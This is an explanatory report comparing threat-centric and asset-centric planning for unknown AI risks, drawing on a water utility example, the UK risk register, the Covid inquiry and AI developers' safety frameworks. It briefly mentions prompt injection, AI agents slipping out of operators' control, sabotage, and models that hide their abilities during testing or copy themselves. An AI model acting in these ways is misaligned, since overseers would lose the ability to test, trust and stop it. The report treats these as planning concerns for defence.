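# Asset-centric versus threat-centric planning for unknown AI risks

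## Two ways to start a plan against unknown AI risks

Threat-centric and asset-centric planning are two ways that governments, companies and public services prepare for harm. A threat-centric planner starts from a list of possible attackers, events or causes and prepares for each one. An asset-centric planner starts from what must not fail and protects it whatever the cause. Most organisations mix the two, and for familiar dangers the starting point may not matter much, since a careful planner arrives at similar precautions either way. It matters more for AI, because some of the harm that AI systems could do is not yet on anyone's list.

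### One water utility, planned twice

DC Water, the utility that serves Washington, D.C., has begun to use AI agents. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cyber security agency CISA and eight other US and allied agencies, describes an agent as software that takes in data, makes decisions and starts actions on its own. (Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves.) At DC Water the agents do office work. The American Water Works Association's *An AI series* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of employees use AI tools, and describes an agent in the personnel department that handles a whole round of contacting people and following up.

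Other utilities have used AI more directly in treating water. Xylem, a water technology company, reports that the Hampton Roads Sanitation District in Virginia, which has 14 wastewater plants, has piloted generative AI for power use and chemical dosing and helped develop an agentic system for utilities. If DC Water took the same step and let its agents suggest chemical doses and pump schedules, it might draw up either of the two hypothetical plans below.

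One planner begins with a list of attacks. A foreign state might break into the pump controllers. A criminal gang might encrypt the billing records and demand a ransom, or an angry former employee might still have a working password. Somebody might hide instructions in a document that an agent will read, which is called prompt injection. The planner chooses a defence for each attack and probably spends the most on those that look most likely.

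Her colleague starts from the requirement that safe water keep flowing. He asks what the flow depends on and how long the city could do without each thing. His list includes pumps, electricity, treatment chemicals, stored water, trustworthy test results and people who can run the plant by hand. He leaves out the billing records because the utility could supply water without them.

| Preparation | From the list of attacks | From the rule about water |
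|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for the known methods of hostile groups | Yes | No |
| Filtering the documents that agents read | Yes | No |
| Offline copies of billing records | Yes | No |
| Stored water, and staff who practise running pumps by hand | Only as a last resort | Yes |
| Water tests that do not pass through the AI system | Perhaps | Yes |
| Separation between office agents and pump controls | Yes | Yes |
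| A command that stops every agent at once | Yes | Yes |

The two planners' entries match in the last two rows, though their reasons differ. The attack planner separates agents from pumps to keep an intruder out, and would test the barrier by hiring someone to break through it. Her colleague separates them so that no fault in the agents, whoever or whatever caused it, can reach the pumps, and would test this by switching the agents off and checking that water still comes out of the taps. Both need the stop command to cover work that an agent has already queued, a requirement stated in the title of Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*.

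An attack in Minnesota offers some evidence of how useful the middle rows are. On 26 and 27 July 2026, hackers hit the control systems of more than 30 community water systems in the state, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, an operator found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped. According to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, the crew took the plant offline while they looked for the cause, and the town drew water from a local tank. Once workers took manual control of the pump, they had the flow back within a couple of hours. The city of Plymouth had communications trouble at two water towers and several wastewater stations and continued operating manually. Neither place needed to know who was responsible to respond this way. The assessment that Iran was probably responsible came out later that week, in The Philadelphia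 Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). Braham's tank and manual controls would also have worked if a faulty AI scheduler had stopped the pump.

Knowing that it was an attack did help afterwards. *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*, from the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, reports that Braham disconnected its plant from the internet, which defends against intruders but would do nothing about a worn-out motor. The case also makes the asset-centric plan look slightly better than it is, because a stopped pump is easy to notice. A town might not notice a wrong chemical dose, and could go on drinking the water while its plan for keeping the water flowing worked perfectly. For that kind of failure, the independent test matters more than the tank. CISA recommends that plants train their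 staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as temperature and vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

### The terms, and why the order matters

Much of the vocabulary comes from the US Department of Homeland Security. In its risk lexicon, DHS (2010) defines a *hazard* as a "natural or man-made source or cause of harm or difficulty" and a *threat* as an occurrence, person, entity or action with the potential to do harm. DHS distinguishes them by whether they are directed at a target, as threats are, but its definition of a threat also includes natural occurrences, which blurs the distinction. A planner who listed only directed threats would leave out a malfunctioning AI agent, so it seems fairer to threat-centric planning to let its list include accidents and breakdowns as well as enemies.

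A *vulnerability* is a feature that makes something susceptible to attack or to a hazard, such as a pump controller that strangers can reach over the internet. A *consequence* is the "effect of an event, incident, or occurrence", which analysts commonly measure in lives, money, lost ability to carry out a mission, and psychological harm.

DHS defines an *asset* as a "person, structure, facility, information, material, or process that has value", but its National Infrastructure Protection Plan does not count people as assets. A planner who followed that convention would list Braham's pump and tank but leave out the operator who noticed the fault. A *function* is the service that assets deliver together, and it can survive the loss of one of them, as Braham's water supply survived the loss of its plant. DHS defines *criticality* as "importance to a mission or function, or continuity of operations";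 in practice, a planner judges it by how severe the consequences of losing the asset or function would be.

A *scenario* joins these parts together. It is a hypothetical situation with a hazard, something that the hazard harms, and the surrounding conditions.

The distinction between starting points has an official form too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets it out in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), also known as Special Publication 800-30, Revision 1. NIST wrote the guide for federal information systems, but the logic carries over to a waterworks. It describes three orientations:

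- A threat-oriented analysis "starts with the identification of threat sources and threat events". The analyst builds scenarios from these and looks for vulnerabilities "in the context of threats".
- An asset/impact-oriented analysis "starts with the identification of impacts or consequences of concern and critical assets". The analyst then looks for events that could lead to those impacts and for adversaries who might seek them.
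- A vulnerability-oriented analysis "starts with a set of predisposing conditions or exploitable weaknesses/deficiencies". The analyst asks what could exploit them and with what result. (A predisposing condition is a circumstance that makes harm more or less likely, such as a site on a flood plain or a computer with no outside connection.)

NIST says all three approaches involve the same activities, "albeit in different order". An analyst who knew everything would produce the same complete table of risks whatever order they worked in. But when knowledge is incomplete, the starting point can "potentially bias the results, causing some risks not to be identified".

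The bias arises because each step in filling the table builds on the one before, so an entry missing at the start never gets a vulnerability, a consequence or a defence. In a threat-oriented analysis, for example, the analyst works out the impact of an attack from what the attacker intends. A dosing model that malfunctions by itself has no intent, so an analyst who reasons only from intent cannot identify the poisoned water as a possible result. A later step narrows the table further. NIST gives a very low likelihood of harm to any event for which the assessor has found no vulnerability or predisposing condition, and sets that event aside until a later assessment. This saves a great deal of work, but it treats undiscovered weaknesses as if they did not exist.

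An asset-oriented analysis has the matching fault, since an asset that nobody names gets no protection. NIST's version also falls short of full asset-centric planning. After naming the asset, NIST's analyst searches for threats to it and may stop worrying if none turn up, whereas the planner at the water utility fills the tank regardless. NIST comes close to his view in one remark, that the most effective remedy is sometimes to redesign the work so that people have a workaround when the information systems fail.

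NIST advises organisations to add a second orientation to whichever one they began with. Its reasoning about missed risks seems sound, but it does not tell a planner which orientation should lead or how much effort each should get. Starting from vulnerabilities helps less with these questions than starting from assets or threats. It is a good way to notice that the office agents share a network with the pump controllers, but it still depends on somebody finding the weakness, and its findings can go into either plan.

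### Three ways for a risk to be unknown

A planner writing a scenario needs a cause and something for it to harm. To rank the scenario against others, she also needs some idea of how likely it is. The meaning of "unknown risk" depends on which of these is missing.

With an *unlisted cause*, the planner knows what she must protect but has not listed the thing that will damage it. With an *unlisted target*, the harm falls on something nobody had listed as critical. In the remaining case, both cause and target are listed, but nobody can say how likely the cause is to reach the target. NIST describes similar sources of uncertainty, including imperfect knowledge of threats, undiscovered vulnerabilities, unrecognised dependencies that lead to unforeseen impacts, and limits on how far the future will resemble the past.

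AI is a good producer of all three, and three of its properties explain most of this.

Some of a trained model's behaviour appears only in use. An engineer writes a conventional controller's rules and can read them, but nobody writes a trained model's behaviour line by line, and tests before purchase cover only the conditions that the testers thought of. Suppose that in a drought the utility draws on a different river, and a dosing model trained on the old river's water recommends the wrong dose. There is no attacker and no broken part, so a list of attacks would not include this failure. It is known as model drift, and CISA lists it in its table of AI risks for plant operators. But CISA marks the table as non-exhaustive, and no table can list a behaviour that no one has yet seen.

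AI is also general-purpose. A pump controller does one job, and its failures mostly affect one place. DC Water's agents find forms, follow up contacts and summarise material for lawyers and the board. A system that can take over almost any task in the building can damage things that no inventory records, such as skill. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may erode the manual skills staff need when the AI or the plant's systems fail. A list of critical assets would include the pumps but very likely not the operators' practice at running them by hand, although that practice brought the water back in Braham. This is a particular problem for asset-centric planning, because the plan for safe water depends on a skill that AI may erode.

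The speed of AI releases also makes it hard to estimate how likely an event is. Suppose a hidden instruction makes an agent change a chemical dose. A planner could find the cause in CISA's table and the dosing system on any waterworks' list of critical equipment, but would still have to estimate how often such an attack would succeed. NIST would have the analyst use the historical record for accidents and consider the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets for attacks. DHS notes that precise estimates from past frequency are generally impossible for new or rare events, and AI changes so fast that there is little time to build a record. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and less than four years later nearly 70% of one water utility's workforce was using AI tools. By the time a year of incidents with one model is available, the supplier may have replaced it with another.

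Analysts can still offer a probability as a degree of belief, which DHS regards as respectable practice. But two analysts may give very different probabilities, with no record to show which is right. NIST also allows planners to assume that adversaries will attempt whatever could do harm, and to rate only the chance that an attempt would do damage. A planner who does this has moved some way from threat-centric towards asset-centric planning, even if she still calls her method threat-centric.

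These pairings are loose. A new release can bring a new behaviour as well as an unreliable statistic, and a general-purpose agent can be the unlisted cause as easily as it can harm the unlisted target. The division is still useful for seeing where each method might work. The tank and the hand pump work against an unlisted cause if somebody notices the failure in time. They don't protect an unlisted target, but a defence that stops an intruder before he reaches anything may help. If the cause and the target are both unlisted, neither planner has anything to start from.

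That last gap is the main reason to consider a third starting point, capabilities-based planning, in which a defender works within a budget to build abilities that are useful across many scenarios rather than fitted to one enemy or event. At the utility, this might mean a repair crew that can rebuild any control system from clean copies, whatever damaged it. A general ability costs money that could have gone to the tank or the network monitoring, and nobody can be sure in advance that it is general enough. Governments and infrastructure operators therefore have to decide which of these starting points, or which mixture, suits AI risks that nobody has yet listed.

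## Listing threats, and how lists of AI threats are drawn up

Threat-centric planning starts from a list of threats, and the UK government explains much of how it draws up its own. Its classified National Security Risk Assessment covers the most serious sudden dangers to the country. The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government, publishes an open version called the National Risk Register. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026. Covid-19 severely tested an earlier edition, and AI companies have since written threat lists with some of the same strengths and faults.

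### From a proposal to a score

Officials collect candidate risks by consulting experts in government departments, the devolved governments, universities and industry, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025). Each risk then gets an owner, usually the department that handles the subject day to day. The energy department, for example, leads on a national power cut. The owner estimates how likely the risk is and how bad it would be, and panels of outside experts challenge the figures. People outside this process have to lobby for new entries. Berry (2026), in *Calling for changes to the national risk register*, reported that she and three fellow MPs had written to two committee chairs and a minister to ask for entries on the UK's lack of control over its own digital systems.

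Giving each entry an owner means that somebody must answer for it, but it probably also favours risks that resemble a department's existing work. If an AI agent contaminated a city's water, responsibility could fall to the officials who oversee water, technology or the response to cyber attacks, and each group might reasonably expect another to propose the risk for the list.

The owner next writes a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst version of the event that experts consider plausible after excluding highly unlikely ones. For river flooding, the scenario in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) is two weeks of flooding in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. The scenario is a compromise, because preparing only for the most likely flood would leave too few pumps and preparing for the worst imaginable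 one would be unaffordable. Nuclear regulators make a similar compromise when they choose which accidents a reactor must withstand.

Leaving highly unlikely versions of a threat out of a scenario depends on knowing which versions those are. Hydrologists can judge this for floods from long records of river levels. There is no such record for AI agents, so the author of a scenario about one would be guessing how extreme a version to include.

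Then come the scores. For accidents and natural events, the owner uses data and modelling to estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in five years. For malicious acts the period is two years, because such threats change faster, and analysts combine the attacker's intent and capability with the target's vulnerability. Impact covers seven kinds of harm, from deaths to damage to the UK's relations abroad. The owner scores each from 0 to 5 and combines them into one figure. The scales for likelihood, deaths and cost run as follows:

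| Score | Chance in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Officials plot every risk on one chart so that readers can compare them, and they attach a confidence rating to each score. The comparison is rough, partly because the likelihoods cover different periods. A 5% chance over two years is about 2.5% a year, while a 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year, but both are plotted at the same likelihood. A malfunctioning AI agent has no hostile intent, so its owner would presumably use the five-year period, which is longer than the time since ChatGPT appeared. The top impact score also has no upper limit. An event that killed 1,001 people and one that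 killed several hundred thousand would both score 5 for deaths, so the chart is a poor guide to how much more to spend on the second.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, responded to the 2023 edition by arguing that officials should assess vulnerability as well as likelihood, including how well existing safeguards work, how ready the responders are and how fast the event would unfold. This seems especially useful for AI, because an operator can already find out whether its staff could stop an agent within a minute, even if nobody knows how often they will need to.

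### From a score to a preparation

If the government prepared only for the events on its list, it would be unprepared for any that the list missed. The UK government states that the classified assessment does not aim to capture every risk. Its compilers choose a range of scenarios that together represent the dangers the country faces, then plan for the consequences that many of them share, such as mass casualties, contamination and the loss of essential services. The government maintains general capabilities for these consequences, including national stockpiles and expert response teams, and can use them whatever caused the emergency.

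The British system is threat-centric when officials gather and score risks, but much closer to capabilities-based planning when they decide what to buy. In principle, this covers an unlisted cause if its consequences resemble those of a listed risk, though Covid showed how much depends on how close the resemblance is.

Some preparation is still specific to individual risks. The UK government (2025) reported in an update on its Covid reforms that the Cabinet Office has written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, setting out when the Cabinet Office would take over the response from the lead department. A risk becomes a priority for a national exercise if officials substantially raise its impact score.

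The list has less influence outside government. Just over 40% of organisations use country or industry risk registers when they look for emerging threats, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from the BCI, a professional body for people who plan for disruption. Only 3.4% of the practitioners in the BCI's research named a pandemic or similar disease as a top concern, although the government puts a pandemic among the most severe risks on the register.

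### AI as a slow risk

AI first appeared in the register in 2023. Tech Monitor reported that critics at the time accused ministers of not knowing how to respond to the dangers of automated systems. The UK government has since left AI off its risk chart. It divides risks into *acute* risks, which are separate events that need an emergency response, and *chronic* risks, which wear away the economy, security or way of life over years. AI counts as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, first published in July 2025, lists it under technology and cyber security. Chronic risks get no likelihood score or reasonable worst-case scenario, because officials consider such estimates less useful for slow, systemic problems.

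The 2026 edition of the National Risk Register has 95 entries, up from 89. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) reports seven new risks, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, and a "digital resilience failure" that draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. AI is part of the reason for including several of these, since it can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. The government has not named an AI system as the cause in any of the new entries that it has described. But the owner of every acute risk must now show how chronic risks such as AI contribute to it.

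There is a good argument for this arrangement. Stored water and manual controls help after any break-in, as they did in Braham, so a separate entry for attacks that use AI would add little. The argument is weaker for an AI agent that does damage with no attacker behind it, the case NIST's threat-oriented analyst misses. A department responsible for "cyber attack: water infrastructure" may not think about the utility's own software.

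In February 2026, an MP asked the government whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied as a Cabinet Office minister that the register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the technology department kept a separate AI risk register that included loss of control. The government had therefore listed the risk, but a local emergency planner or water company working from the National Risk Register would not have found it there.

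By October, ministers were planning for an AI emergency. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), announced work on how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. He also said that ministers were considering how a bill on the cyber security of essential services could protect against loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) includes a warning that a major incident with AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are used to. By the government's definitions, such an incident is an acute risk, and the natural next step would be to give it an owner, a scenario and a place on the chart.

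Narayan reported another measure that does not require a list of attackers. In two pilot programmes, officials used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. Repairing a flaw stops both foreign spies and misbehaving AI agents from exploiting it, but the tools can find only the kinds of flaws they can recognise.

### The wrong pandemic

The best evidence on how a national threat list fails comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024. Its chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, summarized the main finding in her statement, "The UK prepared for the wrong pandemic" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). Officials had planned for pandemic influenza for years but had no comparable plan for a new virus of another kind.

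Influenza was a sensible choice of scenario because it spreads quickly and has caused several pandemics. Officials also assumed that a flu plan would overlap considerably with a plan for any other disease that people catch by breathing. The register also had an entry for emerging infectious diseases, the category Covid belonged to, but the 2017 edition assumed only several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. Covid later appeared on more than 200,000 British death certificates.

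The choice of scenario then shaped the plans built on it. NHS Providers (2024), which represents hospitals and other health service trusts in England, summarised five major flaws that the inquiry found in the assessment of risk. The first was too much reliance on a single scenario, pandemic flu, and the second was a focus on coping with the effects of the disease rather than stopping its spread. The second follows fairly directly from the first, because planners who expect a flu to sweep through the population whatever they do will buy antivirals and plan for extra deaths, and have little reason to build a large system for testing and contact tracing. According to quotations in City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*, nobody had exercised mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns before the pandemic. The inquiry also criticised officials for neglecting how one risk sets off another, paying too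 little attention to long-term harms and vulnerable people, and failing to connect the risk assessment to plans.

The inquiry rejected the defence that officials could not be blamed for missing a virus that did not yet exist. It concluded that Covid was "not a black swan event", and that the government could and should have assessed the risk of a new pathogen reaching pandemic scale. Nobody had named this particular virus, but the class it belonged to was well known. Coronaviruses had already caused SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012.

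General preparations did not make up for the plan's weaknesses either. Officials virtually abandoned the government's 2011 flu plan when Covid arrived. The stockpile of protective equipment was nominally a general capability, but officials had chosen its contents with flu in mind, and the National Audit Office found in 2020 that it held no gowns when hospitals needed them. This suggests that planning for common consequences may not make up for a weak list of threats, since planners judged what was "common" by looking at the scenarios they already had.

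The inquiry made ten recommendations. It wanted the government to:

- abolish the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole of society, and put the Cabinet Office in charge of them;
- assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single worst cases, and consider prevention as well as response;
- adopt one civil emergency strategy for the whole UK;
- bring in outsiders to attack its assumptions, a practice known as red teaming.

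The UK government accepted parts of this. It kept lead departments because, it said, they have the expertise and the relationships with their sectors, but it made the Cabinet Office joint leader on whole-system risks. It rejected the single strategy as unwieldy, given the powers of the devolved governments. It kept worst-case scenarios but promised to review how to give variations more prominence, and it set up the expert panels that now examine departments' figures. It also planned to trial red teams and, with the Royal Academy of Engineering, to pilot a different method, in which assessors ask how well the country's capabilities would cope with a broader range of scenarios. A national pandemic exercise, the largest the UK has held, followed in autumn 2025.

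Officials have widened the register's pandemic entry from a flu-based scenario to one that includes all five routes by which diseases spread, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026). The entry now covers "disease X", a pathogen that nobody has identified. It gives a 5–25% chance of a pandemic within five years, with up to half the population falling ill.

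A list of the routes by which pathogens spread is better for planning than a list of pathogens. Nobody can list every pathogen, and new ones keep appearing, but the routes are few and change slowly, and a new pathogen has to use at least one of them. A planner who has prepared for each route has partly prepared for diseases that do not exist yet. An AI planner might hope to do the same with a short list of the ways an AI system can affect the world, such as sending messages, running code, moving money, operating machinery or persuading people, instead of a long list of things that might go wrong. This list would be less stable than the list of routes, because developers keep connecting AI to new tools.

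### How AI developers write their lists

Listing AI threats with a likelihood and an impact for each, as the register does, has proved difficult. US federal agencies had to assess the risks of AI to the infrastructure sectors they oversee, and the Department of Homeland Security wrote the guidance. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the guidance did not have agencies fully measure how much harm an attack could do or how likely it was.

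The leading developers mostly avoid the question of how likely a threat is by asking what a model can do. Each publishes a safety framework that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Three of these are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 edition), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 edition), and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026 edition). The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) is a public counterpart. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against them since August 2026.

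| Threat | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Under research | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber attack | No threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes, with other key fields of research | Yes | Yes | Within loss of control |
| AI that works against its operators | Yes, as sabotage | Under research | Yes, as an exploratory entry | Yes, as loss of control |
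| Manipulation of people | No | Removed in April 2025 | Added in September 2025 | Yes |

The lists agree most about biological weapons, which show how an entry is drawn up. The analyst starts with a *threat model*, an account of who might do harm, how, and what stops them now. In one such account, a person with basic scientific training wants to make a known pathogen but is stopped by a lack of practical knowledge. The developer then asks whether its AI model supplies that knowledge, and sets a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which its framework requires extra safeguards. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biology at meaningful help to a novice, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give.

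The developer then needs a test that approximates the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with its Claude Opus 4 model and some with only the internet. Those who had the model scored about two and a half times as high. Anthropic could not confirm that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it turned on the safeguards the threshold required. These included tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers, smaller models that monitor conversations and block help with such weapons.

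This is the most precise form of threat-centric planning. Each safeguard exists because of a particular threat model, and an outsider can check the reasoning at every step. Tying safeguards to particular threats also makes the approach narrow. A classifier that blocks questions about pathogens won't stop the same model, running as an agent at a waterworks, from recommending the wrong dose of chlorine. The trial measured the quality of a written plan, which is only part of what a real attacker would need, so the number is a weaker guide to real-world danger than its precision suggests.

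The table doesn't show which categories have been added or dropped over time. OpenAI's first framework, a December 2023 draft, had four categories: cyber security; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion, which it now handles through product usage rules, and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of research subjects. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, meaning the misuse of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings on a large scale. It seems unlikely that the evidence about manipulation had changed that much between April and September. The two companies differed more about whether testing before release is the right way to address the problem. Anthropic's 2026 edition added sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and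 its weapons entries now name only chemical and biological weapons. Early drafts of the EU code included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory must assess, but the final version lists four such risks and omits discrimination.

OpenAI has the most explicit rule for admitting a category. A threat must pass five tests before the company tracks it:

- OpenAI can describe a plausible path from the ability to severe harm.
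- It can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- The harm would be new, in that nobody could do it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to put right.

The rule keeps the list short and stops it from filling up with whatever is in the news, but it also excludes most of what a planner for unknown risks worries about. Nobody can describe a plausible path to harm for a risk they haven't imagined, and a newly imagined risk has no test yet. The fifth condition excludes slow harms, such as the loss of manual skills among plant operators. OpenAI partly makes up for this with its research categories, which cover threats that could become severe but do not yet meet the conditions, such as models that hide their abilities during testing and models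 that copy themselves.

Google DeepMind's approach is looser. Its analysts look for the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then work out the minimum ability each would require. Anthropic revises its list by revising the whole policy, with its board's approval. The EU code goes furthest in making developers look beyond the list. Signatories must assess the four named risks and follow a structured process to identify others that their models might pose to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Regulators would find it hard to judge how well a company has searched, since a short list of additional risks could mean either that the model is safe or that the search was careless.

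### What lists are good for, and how they go stale

Even so, a planner with no list would be worse off. The Covid inquiry could trace the missing scenario to the Department of Health and Social Care and the Cabinet Office's emergencies secretariat because, under the register, someone was responsible for the subject. If the government had planned only for general resilience, the inquiry would have had no specific omission to find, and nobody in particular would have had to correct it. Likewise, a critic of the AI frameworks can point to an empty cell in the table above and ask the company to justify it.

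A list also lets a planner spend money on defences that make sense only against a particular danger, such as vaccines or classifiers for biological weapons. Stored water and spare staff cannot replace these. A list is sometimes updated in time to warn people. The UK government added a cyber attack on water infrastructure to its register twelve days before hackers stopped the pump in Braham, Minnesota. It was learning from earlier attacks on water companies more than showing foresight, but a British water company that read the July edition would have been warned.

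A list of threats can still look orderly and official long after it has become outdated. One sign is a long delay between an event and its entry. The IT outage behind "digital resilience failure" happened in July 2024, and the entry appeared in July 2026. A two-year delay may be tolerable for floods, but several generations of AI models are released in that time. The government has moved to updating its assessment continuously instead of in fixed rounds, which should help. Ministers are also considering how operators of essential services could report near misses, so that a threat can be added before it causes a disaster.

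Another sign is that the people in charge start making important decisions without consulting the list. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company's policy had no threshold for cyber attacks, and Anthropic stated that the policy had not required the decision. The cautious outcome depended on the judgement of the people involved. A threat serious enough to hold back a product should probably have a threshold, so that the next decision does not depend on who makes it. Similarly, British ministers are preparing for an AI emergency that the public register does not contain.

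A test can become outdated even when the threat category it covers is still valid. Once every new model passes a test for dangerous biological knowledge, the developer can no longer use it to distinguish a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one, and has to write a harder test or assume the model is very dangerous. A planner should also be suspicious of a scenario that has stayed the same through several editions, as the flu scenario did.

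The hardest fault to notice in a list of threats is an outdated estimate of consequences. In the 2025 register, UK officials put "water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water" in the lowest of the five impact bands, minor. In the 2026 edition, eighteen months later, they moved it to the highest, catastrophic, the same band as a pandemic. The risk was already on the list, with an owner and a score. According to the government, officials changed the score because further analysis pointed to much more serious effects on essential services, such as hospitals, schools and care homes, than they had expected.

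## Choosing what must not fail in the United States

British officials listed the loss of drinking water before working out how much depended on it, whereas an asset-centric planner works that out first. Since the late 1990s, the US government has given three successive answers to the question of what the country cannot do without: a set of economic sectors, a list of particular assets, and a set of functions. All three are still in use.

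The legal starting point is the definition of critical infrastructure that Congress passed soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The definition mentions no attacker or kind of accident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a policy review written for members of Congress, it is asset-centric and defines criticality by the predicted consequences of loss.

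### Sixteen sectors

At the broadest level, the federal government divides the country's infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with at least one federal agency in charge. Presidents set the sectors by directive. The current directive is National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which Joe Biden issued in April 2024 to replace Barack Obama's 2013 directive. Donald Trump ordered a review of NSM-22 in March 2025, but it was still in force in June 2026, according to *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), a report by the think tank American Security Project. The lead agencies below come from the Congressional Research Service and from a summary of NSM-22 by the law firm Freshfields.

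| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| CISA, on behalf of DHS | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| DHS and the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| DHS and the Department of Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Department of Defense | Defense industrial base |
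| Department of Energy | Energy |
| Department of the Treasury | Financial services |
| Departments of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

AI is not a critical infrastructure sector of its own. Suppose a dosing model at a waterworks went wrong. The waterworks belongs to the Environmental Protection Agency's sector, and the company that made the model probably belongs to information technology, which covers software developers.

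Once a sector is designated as critical infrastructure, its companies can get incident response, cyber security software and threat intelligence from the federal government, often free, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (August 2026). The sector's lead agency also runs a council of government bodies, and the companies form their own council to work with it.

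Companies take on few duties in return. They own much of the infrastructure and mostly decide for themselves how much to spend on protecting it. A 2022 law will require many of them to report cyber incidents to CISA, but in February 2026 DHS was still scheduling meetings to hear comments on the proposed rule.

Good evidence on how well the sectors work is scarce. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2013 study which found that fewer than half of the 16 sectors had an active community of companies, and that the most active sectors had strong trade associations and a specific threat to their members. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that only the Environmental Protection Agency had procedures for checking whether its work as a lead agency was effective.

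In March 2025 DHS also abolished the council that gave companies and officials a legal basis for discussing weaknesses in confidence, along with several advisory boards, including one on AI safety and security. DHS replaced the council with ANCHOR-CI in July 2026.

If a threat nobody had listed damages a water company, the company can reach people through its sector who already know the industry. The 16 US critical infrastructure sectors are much less useful for deciding what must not fail, because they include hotels and shops as well as nuclear reactors.

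### The list of assets

In 2003 George W. Bush's administration also told the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to build a national database of critical facilities. DHS asked the states for nominations, and the database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006. The department's inspector general then found petting zoos and water parks in it alongside dams and nuclear power plants. San Francisco had entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York had entered subway stations one by one. The inspector general also found no assurance that the database included the truly critical assets. These possible omissions are the more serious fault, because planners relying on the database would not know to protect a substation that was missing from it.

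During the Second World War, the Allies also struggled to identify the few industrial targets whose loss would cripple the Axis economy. When bombers did destroy their targets, the wider economy often absorbed the loss. A government listing its own assets can ask the owners about them, but it may be just as wrong about which ones the country could manage without.

In 2007 Congress required a stricter list, classified and updated every year, of assets whose loss would cause a national or regional catastrophe. CISA now compiles it through the National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program. Officials assess each nominated asset by the deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation, and harm to national security that its loss would cause. In May 2021 the list held 1,404 assets, with 88 in the more critical of its two levels. Officials also use the list when deciding which states receive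 preparedness grants.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), which GAO has since updated with notes on CISA's progress, gives the fullest account of how the programme works. Each nomination consists of a piece of infrastructure, a scenario such as a terrorist act or a natural disaster, and the consequences of the disruption. A state nominating a water treatment plant would also have to describe, say, an explosion in the plant's chemical store and estimate how many people would die.

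So even the government's main list of assets depends on assumptions about threats. This is sensible because the harm from losing a treatment plant depends on how it fails. A plant that shuts down for two days does far less damage than one that runs for two days and poisons its customers, so nobody can estimate the consequences without assuming a particular kind of failure. But a plant whose worst failure nobody has imagined may never reach the threshold for the list.

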